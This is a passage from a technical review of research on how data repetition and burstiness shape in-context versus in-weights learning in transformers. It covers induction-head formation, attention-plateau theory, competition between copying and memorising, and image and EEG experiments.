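The claim that one method stops the other now has a mathematical result behind it. Musat and colleagues derived it for their two-layer network. In their data, a fraction f_r of the tokens are so rare that they never recur in training. For the other tokens, the correct next token differs from the usual partner a fraction f_v of the time. They proved that once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient that trains the induction head shrinks to about

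f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

of its former size. If both fractions are 0.1, this comes to 0.19, so the induction head learns from less than a fifth of its original gradient. If both are zero, almost nothing is left. The reason is the one in Reddy's argument: the memorised partner already gives the right answer on the rest of the data, so those examples no longer produce an error.

A second theorem shows that when the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the induction head's gradient is b times as large as with one occurrence, because each occurrence supplies the same evidence while the unrelated pairs cancel out on average. This helps with the complication in Reddy's experiment, since the extra copies increase the gradient even though the context remains full of distractors. However, the proof assumes that the context is much longer than b, which is a poor description of a context with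 eight pairs.

In Musat and colleagues' network, memorising came first and delayed copying, whereas the Omniglot networks with many classes favoured copying early on. The rate argument allows either order, but it implies that whichever method is learned first affects the other. The theorems require simplifications, including fixed value matrices and embeddings that don't overlap, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is in an ordinary transformer.

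Some evidence comes from varying the network while keeping the data the same. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary 12-layer transformer with two alternatives on Omniglot. One, the looped network, applies a block of four layers three times, and the other starts with four layers and grows to 12 by duplicating them. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that memorising was useless, both alternatives learned to copy sooner than the ordinary network. When the labels were fixed, both kept more of their in-context learning than the ordinary network and did less well on the in-weights test. So the networks that learned to copy sooner when memorising was useless also relied on copying more when memorising was possible, as Reddy's argument predicts. But the looped network has fewer separate weights for storing associations, and it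 had by far the lowest in-weights accuracy, so slower or weaker memorising may explain part of its result.

The competition can also be described in terms of prediction error instead of speed. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, led by a different Chan from the Omniglot study) analyses a model with a gate that chooses between an in-context predictor and an in-weights one, and derives the conditions for each from their prediction errors. On this account, a network can switch methods when the other becomes more accurate, even long after the first has formed.

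### When only some sequences are bursty

Reddy's paper also reports an important limit to this explanation. Whenever the bursty fraction p_B was below 1, the network ended up with the in-weights solution. This seems to contradict the Omniglot experiments, where networks trained on 90% bursty data relied more on the context than on their weights.

Reddy's result occurs because copying can't completely solve mixed data. Suppose p_B is 0.9 and there are 1,024 classes. A network that only copies has to guess on nearly all of the random sequences. Even if it spreads its guesses evenly over the 32 labels, they add about 0.34 to the average loss. Copying can't remove this loss, so training keeps pushing the network to memorise. Since the random sequences include every class, the network can eventually use the associations it learns from them to answer the bursty sequences too.

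This explains why memorising continues, but not why copying is absent at the end. A network could keep both, as it did when the data included new classes. Either memorising finished before the induction head formed, or the head formed and later faded. The paper gives only the final outcome, and Reddy's 2023 preprint marks the result as "not shown", so there are no training curves to distinguish the two possibilities.

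Reddy's account probably disagrees with the Omniglot experiments because it describes where training ends, and the Omniglot scores were measured when the researchers stopped. Chan and colleagues stopped training while their networks with 12,800 equally common classes still used only the context. But they also saw some networks that preferred the context early on move towards memorising as training continued. Singh and colleagues point out that this shift is expected whenever some sequences have no relevant example, and that in the original runs with less bursty data, use of the context had already begun to decline.

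The Omniglot networks also had far more to memorise. Identifying one of 12,800 labels takes almost 14 bits per class, compared with 5 bits for one of 32, and each Omniglot class consisted of 20 different drawings, whereas each of Reddy's consisted of nearly identical vectors. Slow memorising would let copying dominate for a long time, even if not permanently. Later image experiments use the same mixture. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), for example, all the supervised networks trained on data that were 90% bursty.

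Repetition can also change the course of training on data that are mostly random. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a related task in which only a quarter of the sequences were bursty. With little repetition, the networks first went through a phase of memorising pairs, but they tended to skip this phase as B increased. One would expect this if more repetition lets the network start using the context before it has memorised much.

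When every sequence in the data is bursty, copying can bring the loss close to zero, so the explanation predicts that memorising should stop. In-context learning did persist in Reddy's simulations. But when Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on such data for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as the original experiments, in-context learning faded while the loss continued to fall. Reddy suggests that larger networks may go on memorising slowly. That is plausible because this kind of loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so some gradient always remains. If Reddy is right, learning to copy first only slows memorising.

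In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), copying gives way to a strategy that combines stored associations with the labels in the context, rather than to plain memorising. The two strategies coexist for a long stretch of training before the later one takes over. A contest between two separate methods reasonably describes how these networks first learn to copy, but it is too simple for what happens afterwards.

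## Second explanation: repetition gives attention an easier target and shortens the plateau

Reddy's explanation depends on repetition making copying faster to learn, but his formula covers only contexts where each class appears once. Zucchet and colleagues derived how much training time repetition should save on any task whose answer depends on a few tokens in a long context. An untrained network spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant tokens have little influence on its output and provide little training signal. Repeating a relevant token gives it a larger share of the attention from the start, which shortens the plateau.

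### A task with one relevant token

The theory starts from a small regression task. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The correct output is

y* = W\*x_T

where x_T is the last token and W\* is a fixed d × d matrix. The other T − 1 tokens are noise. The network has to learn to attend to the last position and to apply W\* to what it finds there.

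Zucchet and colleagues replace the transformer with a single simplified attention layer:

y = W Σ softmax(a)_t x_t

The vector a and the matrix W are both adjustable. The vector contains one score for each position, and the softmax converts these scores into attention weights. An ordinary attention head computes its attention weights by comparing the contents of tokens, but this layer can only learn to weight some positions more than others.

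W\* is the same in every sequence, so the network stores it in its weights. The task therefore involves learning where to attend, but not in-context learning as such.

Before training, every position gets 1/T of the attention, and the output is W times the average of all the tokens. If attention stayed like this, even the best W would reduce the loss by only a fraction 1/T (0.2% for a context of 512 tokens), so nearly all the improvement has to come from changes in attention.

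### Two quantities that speed each other up

Under some simplifying assumptions, two numbers describe the whole course of training. The first, w, measures how far W has moved in the direction of W\*. It starts at 0 and ends at √d. The second, Δa, is the attention advantage, which is the last position's score minus the score of any other position. It determines the share of attention that the last position gets:

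s = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)exp(−Δa))

The two numbers change at these rates:

dw/dt = s(√d − sw)/d − (1 − s)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = s(1 − s) [ w(√d − sw)/d + (1 − s)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

In both equations, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise.

At the start, w is zero, so the second equation gives a rate of zero, because attending to the right token has no benefit while W maps every token to zero. The first equation gives a small positive rate of 1/(T√d), because the relevant token makes up only 1/T of the average that W receives. With T = 512 and d = 64, this rate is 1/4,096 per unit of time, and w has to reach 8. If the rate stayed constant, that would take about 33,000 units of time.

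It takes far less time because each quantity speeds up the other. Once w is above zero, attending to the last token reduces the loss, so Δa begins to grow. The relevant token then gets more weight in the average, which makes w grow faster. Learning follows a similar order in Reddy's model, where the classifier learns to recognise labels before the attention parameters can change.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that w overshoots its final value. While attention is still partly diluted, a larger W compensates for the weak signal, and w falls back as attention sharpens.

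### How long the plateau lasts

Close to the start, both w and Δa are small and s is about (1 + Δa)/T. If T and d are large, the equations reduce to

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw

with λ = 1/(T√d). The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. At first w grows like λt and Δa like (λt)²/2, so attention lags behind the weights. Later both grow exponentially, and the time they take to multiply by a fixed factor is proportional to 1/λ, which is T√d.

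Putting this solution into the loss gives the time it takes to fall by a fraction ε:

escape time ≈ (T√d / 2) ln(2εT√d)

Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the plateau is proportional to T√d. Doubling the context roughly doubles it, and so does quadrupling the dimension.

The formula describes this scaling better than it predicts actual times. With T = 512, d = 64 and ε = 0.8, it gives about 18,000 time units, roughly three times too many. The approximation treats attention as growing in proportion to 1 + Δa, but attention grows like exp(Δa).

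Keeping the exponential gives a better estimate. While s is still small, the rates are

dw/dt = λ exp(Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw exp(Δa)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dΔa/dw = w, so Δa = w²/2. Substituting this into the first equation and integrating gives an escape time of √(π/2)/λ, or about 1.25T√d, with no logarithm. For the same T and d, this is about 5,100 units.

This version also shows why the plateau ends so abruptly. When w reaches 1, about 68% of the escape time has passed, but attention to the relevant token is only 1.6 times its starting value. Attention is 90 times its starting value by the time w reaches 3, with about 0.3% of the escape time remaining.

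### What B copies change

Now suppose the relevant token appears B times in the context, always at the same positions. Before training, the copies together get B/T of the attention instead of 1/T. If s stands for their combined share, the two equations keep the same form, with T − B in place of T − 1. The growth rate becomes

λ = B / (T√d)

so the escape time is proportional to T√d/B. Four copies should make the plateau about a quarter as long. Put another way, the target is less sparse, because the network has to find any of B positions among T instead of just one.

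Zucchet and colleagues simulated the simplified model and measured the time until the loss fell to a fifth of its initial value. Their fitted law was

plateau = 1.51 T^0.99 B^−0.99 d^0.49

with an R² of 0.999, so the exponents are almost exactly the predicted 1, −1 and 1/2. For T = 512 and d = 64, the law gives about 5,600 time units with B = 1 and 1,400 with B = 4.

The runs behind this law kept T at 4,096 and varied B and d. The fit treats T/B as one quantity, so it assumes that T and B have exponents of equal size. Separate runs without repetition varied T and also closely matched the theory, which supports using the law for shorter contexts.

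### What the simplified model leaves out

The derivation assumes that attention starts uniform, W starts at zero, T and d are large, and B is much smaller than T. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Zucchet and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by training the simplified layer with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, random initial weights and T = d = 256, and its behaviour still closely matched the equations.

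The restriction to fixed positions is more serious. In text, a repeated name can appear anywhere, so a network has to recognise it by its content. Zucchet and colleagues argue that repetition should still help because it will increase the gradients for whatever parameters produce the attention scores.

The prediction that the plateau shrinks by a factor of B also depends on how the copies share parameters. The reduced equations treat Δa as a single parameter, so the gradients from all B copies add. If each position's score were a separate parameter, it would receive only the gradient from its own copy, and the same calculation would give a plateau shorter by a factor of √B, or two for four copies. Ordinary transformers are closer to the shared case, since the same query and key matrices produce the scores at every position.

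Finally, the simplified layer has to be tested with the same number of copies it had in training, because it learns to divide its attention among B fixed positions and fails if only one of them holds the relevant token. A shorter plateau therefore means the layer learns an easier task sooner. Testing whether repetition helps a network learn the original task sooner requires more realistic models.

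### The same task in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues next trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on a harder version of the task. The relevant tokens appeared at random positions, and an extra number attached to each token marked whether it was relevant. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. This time the fitted law was

plateau = 0.76 d^1.29 T^0.80 B^−0.80

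measured in training steps, with an R² of 0.995. Since 4^0.80 is about 3, four copies shorten the plateau by a factor of about three. With d = 64 and a context of 256 tokens, that is a drop from roughly 13,700 steps to 4,500.

So repetition still helps, but somewhat less than in the simplified model. Doubling the dimension d multiplies the plateau's length by about 2.4, much more than the 1.4 the theory predicts. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to what lengthens or shortens the plateau, but not to the exponents for a real transformer.

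The exponents also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The transformer used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The last column of the table below shows how much four copies would shorten the plateau if the exponent on B always matched the one on T. Only the first two rows come from experiments that varied B.

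| Model and training method | Exponent on T | Exponent on d | Implied saving from four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 | 3.9 times |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | 3.0 times |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | 2.2 times |
| One layer, one head, plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 | 4.4 times |

With plain gradient descent, the exponent on T is close to the theoretical value of 1. Adam was up to almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions and made the plateau less sensitive to context length. If the benefit of repetition follows the same pattern, it should be smaller under Adam, which is more commonly used to train transformers.

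The exponent on T also depended on the type of cue. It fell from 0.58 to about 0.3 when the relevant token stayed at one position throughout training, so that the network could find it by position alone. Context length is a bigger obstacle when the network has to find the token by a feature, as an induction head does when it matches a query.

### Why repetition across samples also helps

The theory also covers cross-sample repetition. In each sequence, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with the same fixed token with probability p, and otherwise used a fresh random token as usual. This made one token much more common than the rest, as in data with skewed class frequencies.

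This helps the network learn the weights faster. The attention target is just as sparse, because each context still has only one relevant position, but the network sees the common token often, so W soon maps it to the right output. Attending to the relevant position then becomes useful for that token, and Δa starts to grow. Since the position is the same for every token, the extra attention also gives the network a clearer signal for learning the rest of W\*.

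In the simplified model, the plateau becomes proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With no repetition, this is T√d as before. If the relevant token is always the same, it is T regardless of dimension, because the network has only one direction to learn. With d = 64, a p of 0.2 shortens the plateau by a factor of about 1.8, and a p of 0.4 by about 3.3. The plateau shortens by the same factors even when the test contains no repeated token.

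The advantage is temporary because each sequence with the common token leaves one fewer for learning the other tokens, so a network trained on varied data eventually does better. Cross-sample repetition also sped up learning in the transformer, especially when d was larger, but no power law fitted the results well.

### Associative recall

The regression task requires learning only one attention pattern, while an induction head needs two. To test whether the theory extends to induction heads, Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on associative recall. In the sequence "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, Z", for example, the final Z is the query and the answer is Y, the value paired with Z earlier in the sequence. The value for each key changes at random between sequences, so the network cannot memorise the pairs.

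The researchers first varied the size of the task without any repetition. They measured how many steps the network took to reach 5% accuracy and obtained

plateau = 0.55 × (number of possible tokens)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

with an R² of 0.982. For 256 possible tokens and 32 pairs, this is about 107,000 steps. Doubling the number of possible tokens multiplies the time by 1.7, but doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by 4.8.

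Context length therefore matters much more here than in the regression task. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is because the network has to learn two sparse patterns together. The previous-token pattern appeared in the third layer and the matching pattern in the fourth, and both developed in a single transition. If each pattern is slow to form in a long context and depends on the other, their effects on the length of the plateau could multiply.

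The next experiments added two kinds of repetition. For within-context repetition, the query's pair appeared B times on average, with B set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. For cross-sample repetition, the query was one of two favoured tokens with probability p and any token otherwise. At p = 0.4 and 256 possible tokens, each favoured token would be the query about 20% of the time, compared with 0.2% for any other. The favoured tokens still had new values in every sequence, so memorising their answers could not help the network.

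All the tests used contexts without repetition, which removes the main weakness of the simplified model, where the test had as many copies as the training data. Within-context repetition still made the ability appear up to about four times sooner, and cross-sample repetition up to about twice as soon, although too much of either led to poor test performance. The within-context result is the most direct evidence for this explanation, since networks trained on repeated pairs learned sooner to find a pair that appeared only once.

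The size of the effect is harder to explain. If B copies divided the number of pairs by B, the exponent of 2.25 would predict that two copies shorten the plateau by a factor of 4.8 and four copies by a factor of 23. The measured reductions were far smaller. In their slides, Zucchet and colleagues describe the training curves with repetition as "messy", and they did not obtain a clean power law for them. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect but not a particular exponent.

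### Does repetition shorten the effective context?

One likely reason for the smaller savings is that repetition makes only one of the two attention patterns less sparse. With four copies of a pair, the query has four correct values to attend to instead of one. But each value still has only one key immediately before it, so the previous-token head's target is unchanged.

Two later mathematical analyses help separate these effects. The 2025 paper by Muşat and colleagues, which found a quadratic dependence on context length, also derived the order in which the parts of the induction head appear. With N pairs in the context, the read-out of the retrieved label appears first, after a time proportional to N. The matching step comes next and the previous-token head last, both after a time proportional to N².

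The square comes from the dilution of attention in both layers, as in Reddy's formula. This exponent of 2 agrees reasonably well with the measured 2.25 and supports the idea that the two patterns multiply each other's delays.

Muşat and colleagues also conjecture that burstiness reduces the effective context length by bringing items from the same class closer together. They didn't test this, and their model isn't suited to testing it, because its contexts contain no repeated items and its random position vectors carry no information about how far apart two pairs are. In Zucchet and colleagues' theory, repetition shortens the plateau because the copies take up more of the context, regardless of how far apart they are.

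If B copies reduced the effective number of pairs from N to N/B, the quadratic law would shorten the plateau by a factor of B², or 16 for four copies. The 2026 gradient analysis by Musat and colleagues points to a smaller effect. In its theorem on burstiness, the gradient for the induction head is proportional to the number of copies. If the gradient is B times as large throughout the plateau, plain gradient descent should get through it B times as fast, or four times as fast for four copies.

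The theorem needs a long context because the copies share a fixed total of attention, and with n pairs this sharing changes the result by a relative amount of order b/n. The plateau also lasts longest in long contexts.

The roughly fourfold speedup measured in associative recall, with up to eight copies, fits a linear effect better than a quadratic one, but this is weak evidence because those networks were trained with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so multiplying every gradient by four would leave the steps almost unchanged. Under Adam, repetition must help in some other way, such as by making the useful part of the gradient larger relative to the noise. Musat and colleagues' training runs all used b = 1, so they don't test the prediction either.

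The evidence therefore supports an explanation based on the number of copies better than one based on a shorter context. Distance could still matter in networks whose position encodings favour nearby tokens. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of copies fixed and varying only the gaps between them.

### Evidence that attention is the bottleneck

The explanation also assumes that a network stays on the plateau because it hasn't yet learned where to attend. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested this in Pythia, a family of language models with many checkpoints saved during training. For each of several abilities, including continuing a repeated string, they found the first checkpoint at which a model succeeded. They then ran the previous checkpoint with 16 of its attention heads using the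 later checkpoint's attention patterns. This recovered most of the improvement, although everything else in the model came from the earlier checkpoint.

They chose the 16 heads with the largest individual effects, so the result doesn't mean that any change in attention would have the same effect. It does show that the earlier model could already use the right information once it attended to it. We would expect this if the weights that process a token begin to develop before the model learns to attend to it, as in Zucchet and colleagues' equations.

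Baherwani and colleagues also found a task that was sometimes harder to learn when the attention pattern was less sparse, which complicates the link between sparsity and difficulty. They trained a transformer to produce a second row of bits from a row of random bits. Each new bit depended on whether the sum of a fixed subset of the original bits was odd or even, so larger subsets required less sparse attention. The network always learned when the subsets were very small or very large. Medium-sized subsets were harder, and with 32 bits in the row the network couldn't learn them at all.

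This doesn't contradict the theory of repetition. In the bit task, the network needs every bit in the subset, and there are many more possible subsets of medium size. For example, 16 bits have 560 subsets of three but 12,870 subsets of eight. When a context contains B copies of the same token, any one of them is enough. Repetition gives attention an easier target because the copies are interchangeable. Adding relevant tokens that each contain different information would not have the same effect.

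### From faster learning to a preference for copying

Zucchet and colleagues argue from their results that bursty data favour in-context over in-weights learning because the induction head forms earlier. Their experiments show that the head forms earlier more convincingly than they show that this favours in-context learning. Copying is the only way to succeed at associative recall, so the experiment measures how fast a network learns to copy, not whether it would copy rather than memorise if both worked.

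Reddy argues that if copying and memorising compete to reduce the same loss, anything that speeds up copying makes it more likely to come first. Zucchet and colleagues' theory is compatible with this argument and offers a reason for the difference in speed it needs. However, a shorter plateau will not change the outcome if the network still memorises the training data before the plateau ends.

The argument also requires repetition to speed up copying more than memorising. This is plausible for the Omniglot task. A network that has memorised a character's label can give it from the query image alone, so extra copies in the context do little to help it memorise. But some in-weights learning does require searching the context. To answer a question about a person from stored facts, for example, a language model may first have to attend to the person's name several words back. Similarly, in the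 regression task the network has to find a token and then apply a mapping stored in its weights, and repetition within the context shortens the plateau there too. So the theory predicts that repetition speeds up learning whenever the answer depends on finding a repeated token, but favours copying over memorising only when the memorised answer doesn't require that search.

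## Third explanation: exact copies make matching easy to learn

Zucchet and colleagues' theory depends on how many relevant tokens a context contains, not on how hard they are to recognise. Different drawings of one character are harder to recognise than text tokens, which are identical each time they occur. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters for In-Context Learning* that repetition works best when the repeated item is identical. When they put an exact copy of the query image in the context, their networks learned to use the context in several cases where other images of the same class had no effect.

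The conference version of this work is *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) later added a larger image collection and narrowed one of the claims.

### Two parts that depend on each other

The argument starts from the two halves of an induction head, the previous-token head and the matching step. Muşat and colleagues point out that a label and the query have no information in common at first, so the matching step has nothing to match until the previous-token head has written each image into the position of its label. The previous-token head doesn't contribute to the answer until the matching step uses its output. Neither half therefore gets a learning signal while the other is missing.

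Bratulić and colleagues propose that an exact copy makes the matching step almost trivial. Suppose the previous-token head passes an image's vector x on unchanged. The attention score between the query's vector q and that stored image is then

score = qᵀMx

where the matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. If x is a copy of q, M can simply be the identity matrix. The score is then the ordinary dot product, and no other vector of the same length can score higher than the copy. This works even with an untrained image encoder, because identical images always produce identical vectors. Two different drawings of a character may start out no closer together than drawings of different characters, so the network also has to learn what they have in common. With copies, it can skip this and start on the previous-token head.

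Taken literally, the claim that neither half gets any signal is too strong. In Reddy's formula, a ninth of each label's attention goes to the preceding image even before training, so the matching step gets a faint signal. Networks also learn from the context on Omniglot without exact copies. The dependence must therefore delay learning rather than prevent it.

Singh and colleagues tested this dependence more directly by holding parts of the circuit fixed during training, and found that the parts do slow each other's learning. When they gave the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, the plateau and the sudden drop in the loss remained much as before. When they also supplied the content that the previous-token head copies, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they fixed the read-out of the label as well, only the matching step was left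 to learn, and the loss fell much more smoothly.

However, their default dataset had only one image for each of 50 characters, so every query had an exact copy in its context, and the plateau still occurred. Exact copies may shorten the delay, but they don't remove it. They also don't simplify the read-out of the label, which Singh and colleagues found to be a third source of delay. Even with exact copies, the matching step took longer to learn when they added more characters, probably because the network had to distinguish the copy from a wider variety of images.

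### Four kinds of context

Bratulić and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and eight heads per layer and a small image encoder, both from scratch. The data followed Chan and colleagues' design, with eight labelled images per context, fixed labels and 90% bursty sequences. In the other 10%, the standard sequences, the context never contained the query's class.

The researchers varied whether the context of each bursty sequence contained three examples of the query's class or one, and whether these were different images or copies of the query image. With three examples, a second class also appeared three times, as in the original design. With one example, the other seven images came from seven different classes. The order was random, so the network could not find the relevant image by its position.

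The in-context test used 23 characters that were not in the training data. It had a two-way version, with four images from each of two classes (chance 50%), and a harder four-way version, with two images from each of four classes (chance 25%). These were the results on Omniglot:

| Examples of the query's class | Different images | Copies of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Three | learns from the context | learns best and most stably |
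| One | does not learn from the context | peaks about as high as with three different images |

The bottom row is the best evidence for this explanation. Both conditions have the same number of classes and one relevant example among eight, so they differ only in whether that example is identical to the query. A figure caption in the appendix says the single copy fails, but this appears to be a mistake, since the accompanying text and the journal article both say it succeeds. Copies did not reduce accuracy on the in-weights test, and they made in-context learning fade less as training continued.

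The result also helps explain why Reddy's networks could learn from a single relevant example. Items from the same class were nearly identical in his data, so his baseline was close to the single-copy condition. In Zucchet and colleagues' associative recall task, the repeated key was always the same token. Neither experiment had the difficulty that makes one example insufficient on Omniglot. However, more variation within classes favoured in-context learning in both Reddy's experiments and those of Chan and colleagues.

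### Whether copies replace burstiness

Bratulić and colleagues originally concluded that repetition matters more than burstiness, and that with a single exact copy burstiness "is no longer needed". This is true only if "burstiness" means several examples of the query's class. A context with one copy has B = 1, and nine in ten training sequences had such a context, whereas random sampling would rarely include any relevant example. The experiment therefore shows that one exact repetition can be enough, but not that a network can learn from the context without any repetition.

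In the journal article, Bratulić and colleagues make the narrower claim that "high burstiness is not essential", which the Omniglot results do support. But the number of examples still matters, since three copies worked better than one, and three different images worked when a single image did not.

An appendix to the 2025 work also compares three levels of burstiness without copies, and in-context accuracy was better at higher levels. At one level, each sequence had three images of the query's class and five images from five other classes, so a network could do well by repeating the most common label without comparing any images. The three levels therefore differ in how much they reward matching as well as in the number of relevant examples, which weakens the comparison as evidence about the number of examples.

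All the results are averages over three training runs, which is few for an ability that can appear in one run and not in the next. Bratulić and colleagues report large differences between runs when the labels were easy to memorise, and an average of three can hide a run that failed completely. But they consider the ranking of the conditions clear. They also found that results depended on the design of the image encoder and on how they set the initial weights. A longer warm-up, the period at the start when training steps gradually get larger, improved in-context learning.

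### Attention in a smaller network

To see whether copies help the previous-token head to form, Bratulić and colleagues trained networks with three layers and one head per layer. They compared three different images of the query's class with three copies, and measured the average attention

- from each label to the image just before it, which is the job of the previous-token head
- from the query to the correct labels, which is the matching step
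- from the query to other images of its class
- from each image to image positions, as a sign that the head only separates images from labels

The network trained with copies developed both parts of an induction head and learned from the context. The previous-token pattern appeared in the second of its three layers and the matching pattern in the third. When the network's ability to learn from the context later faded, attention from the query to the correct labels fell too. The network trained on different images never developed a previous-token head or learned from the context, although the 12-layer network did learn from the context when trained on the same kind of data.

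These measurements show that copies lead to an induction head in a network that otherwise wouldn't form one. They are weaker evidence for why copies have this effect, because we would expect a network that learns from the context to have this circuit whatever the reason for its success. The explanation predicts that the matching step becomes usable first and that this allows the previous-token head to form, but Bratulić and colleagues did not establish this order.

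One measurement fits this explanation poorly. In the network that failed, the query attended strongly to other images of its own class, so the network had learned to recognise similar images, at least to some extent. It lacked a link from those images to their labels. Attention only reaches back to earlier positions, so an image's position cannot contain the label that comes after it, and finding the right image gives the network no label to copy. Difficulty in recognising similar images therefore can't be the whole reason for the failure, unless the network learned to recognise them too late for it to matter.

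Singh and colleagues' method could settle this. Researchers would give a network a working matching step from the start and train it on different images. If the explanation is right, a previous-token head should form as readily as it does with copies.

### Photographs and textures

Burstiness without copies failed on three harder image collections: CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), Caltech-101 (larger photographs of objects) and DTD (pictures of textures). The researchers trained networks on 80, 91 and 37 classes respectively and tested them on the rest. The networks stayed at chance on new classes when each bursty context held three different images of the query's class, but learned from the context on all three collections when it held three copies. Bratulić and colleagues call the results strong, though accuracy on the four-way test remained below 50% (chance was 25%).

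They attribute the failure to the images, which vary more within a class than handwritten characters do and so are harder to match. But these collections also have far fewer classes, between 37 and 91. On Omniglot, burstiness without copies gave poor and unstable results with 600 classes or fewer, so one would expect it to fail on these collections even if the images were easy to match.

The journal article's experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, help to separate these explanations. Bratulić and colleagues trained networks on 50, 100 or 950 classes, with copies in 80% of the bursty sequences or in none. At all three sizes, copies produced in-context learning and burstiness alone did not. A shortage of classes probably doesn't explain why burstiness alone failed on ImageNet, even with 950 classes, because Omniglot networks with 1,000 classes usually did learn in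 context from bursty sequences without copies. The comparison is imperfect, because the ImageNet classes had 100 training images each instead of 18, and in Singh and colleagues' earlier experiments more images per class weakened in-context learning.

The ImageNet copies were not always exact either. The researchers randomly cropped and flipped training images, so two copies of a photograph could differ slightly. Near-copies are evidently similar enough to help.

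### Brain recordings

Bratulić and colleagues also applied the method to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The network had to identify which movement a person was imagining, such as moving the left hand or the feet. EEG signals are noisy and vary a lot between people, so a classifier trained on one group often does badly on another. A network that could learn from a few labelled recordings of a new person would not need retraining.

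The researchers had five datasets. They trained on four and tested on the fifth, and did this for three choices of test dataset, called BNCI, HGD and Zhou. An encoder turned each three-second recording into a single token. In the test, the context contained three recordings from each of three classes, and the query came from a different person, so chance was 33.3%. These are the journal article's accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs:

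| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% ± 0.3 | 33.6% ± 0.4 | 33.3% ± 0.4 |
| Bursty, with label swapping | 35.2% ± 0.7 | 35.6% ± 0.4 | 38.8% ± 1.2 |
| Bursty, with label swapping and exact copies | 37.6% ± 0.5 | 39.7% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.3 |

Label swapping means giving some items the wrong label on purpose, which makes memorising harder.

The full method beats chance by 14 points on Zhou, but only by 4 points on BNCI and 6 on HGD. A network with 37.6% accuracy is wrong on about five recordings out of eight. The gains are probably real, since they are large compared with the variation between runs, but the BNCI and HGD networks would be of little practical use.

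Copies account for only part of the improvement. Adding them to label swapping raised accuracy by 2.4, 4.1 and 8.8 points, and the table has no results for copies without swapping. Bratulić and colleagues also chose the rates of copying and swapping that worked best for each test dataset, using copies in 90% of the bursty sequences for BNCI and Zhou and in all of them for HGD. If they chose these rates using accuracy on the test dataset itself, the results somewhat overstate how well the method would do on new data.

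### Making memorising harder

Bratulić and colleagues swap labels because of their other main claim, that a network is more likely to learn from the context when memorising is difficult. If memorising is easy, the network can solve the task that way before it develops an induction head. This is close to Reddy's argument about learning rates. It concerns memorisation, the competing strategy, rather than the matching step, so an explanation based only on exact copies would not need it.

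Bratulić and colleagues first varied the number of Omniglot characters from 200 to 1,600, using bursty sequences without copies. More characters slowed memorising and improved in-context learning. At 1,000 characters, most runs succeeded but some failed, and at 1,600 the results were strong and stable. Chan and colleagues had emphasised that a large number of classes leaves many of them rare, whereas Bratulić and colleagues treat rarity as just one way to make memorising harder.

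Next, they swapped labels in 20% of all sequences, using sets of 200, 400 or 600 characters. They replaced the query's label with another class's label, and if the sequence was bursty, they also gave that new label to the context examples of the query's class. In-context learning now appeared at all three sizes, including 200, where it had failed without swapping.

Swapping does more than slow memorising, though. In a swapped bursty sequence, the usual label is wrong and only the context gives the right one. Suppose a network with 200 classes ignores the context. Its best option is to give the usual label a probability of 0.8 and divide the other 0.2 among the remaining 199, for an average loss of

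−0.8 ln(0.8) − 0.2 ln(0.2/199) ≈ 1.56

A network that copies whenever the context contains a match has this loss only on the 10% of sequences without one, so its average loss is about 0.16. Most of the remaining improvement therefore requires copying. The experiment resembles Chan and colleagues' use of several labels per character, where memorising was also not enough.

Another experiment better isolates the effect of making memorising harder. With 600 characters, Bratulić and colleagues swapped labels only in the standard sequences, whose contexts contain no useful example. Every bursty sequence kept its usual labels, so the noise didn't make copying any more useful there. In-context accuracy still rose as they added more noise, while in-weights accuracy fell. This is good evidence that making memorising harder is enough to encourage copying.

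They also made every image its own class, which turned 200 characters with 18 images each into 3,600 classes. Networks now learned strongly from the context, whereas the ordinary 200-class networks, trained on bursty sequences without copies, had not. This setup made memorising harder, but it also meant that any relevant example in the context had to be a copy of the image being classified, and the networks trained entirely on bursty sequences. The combination therefore works, but the result doesn't show that harder memorising caused the improvement.

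The comparison of skewed and equal class frequencies has a similar problem. At each of three dataset sizes, networks trained on skewed data learned better from the context, which Bratulić and colleagues attribute to skewed data being harder to memorise. But the skewed datasets also had more classes (463, 992 and 1,551 characters, against 200, 400 and 600), which could explain the advantage by itself. In a separate comparison where both datasets had 992 characters, equal frequencies with exact copies gave better in-context learning than skewed frequencies without them, so skew is not necessary for in-context learning.

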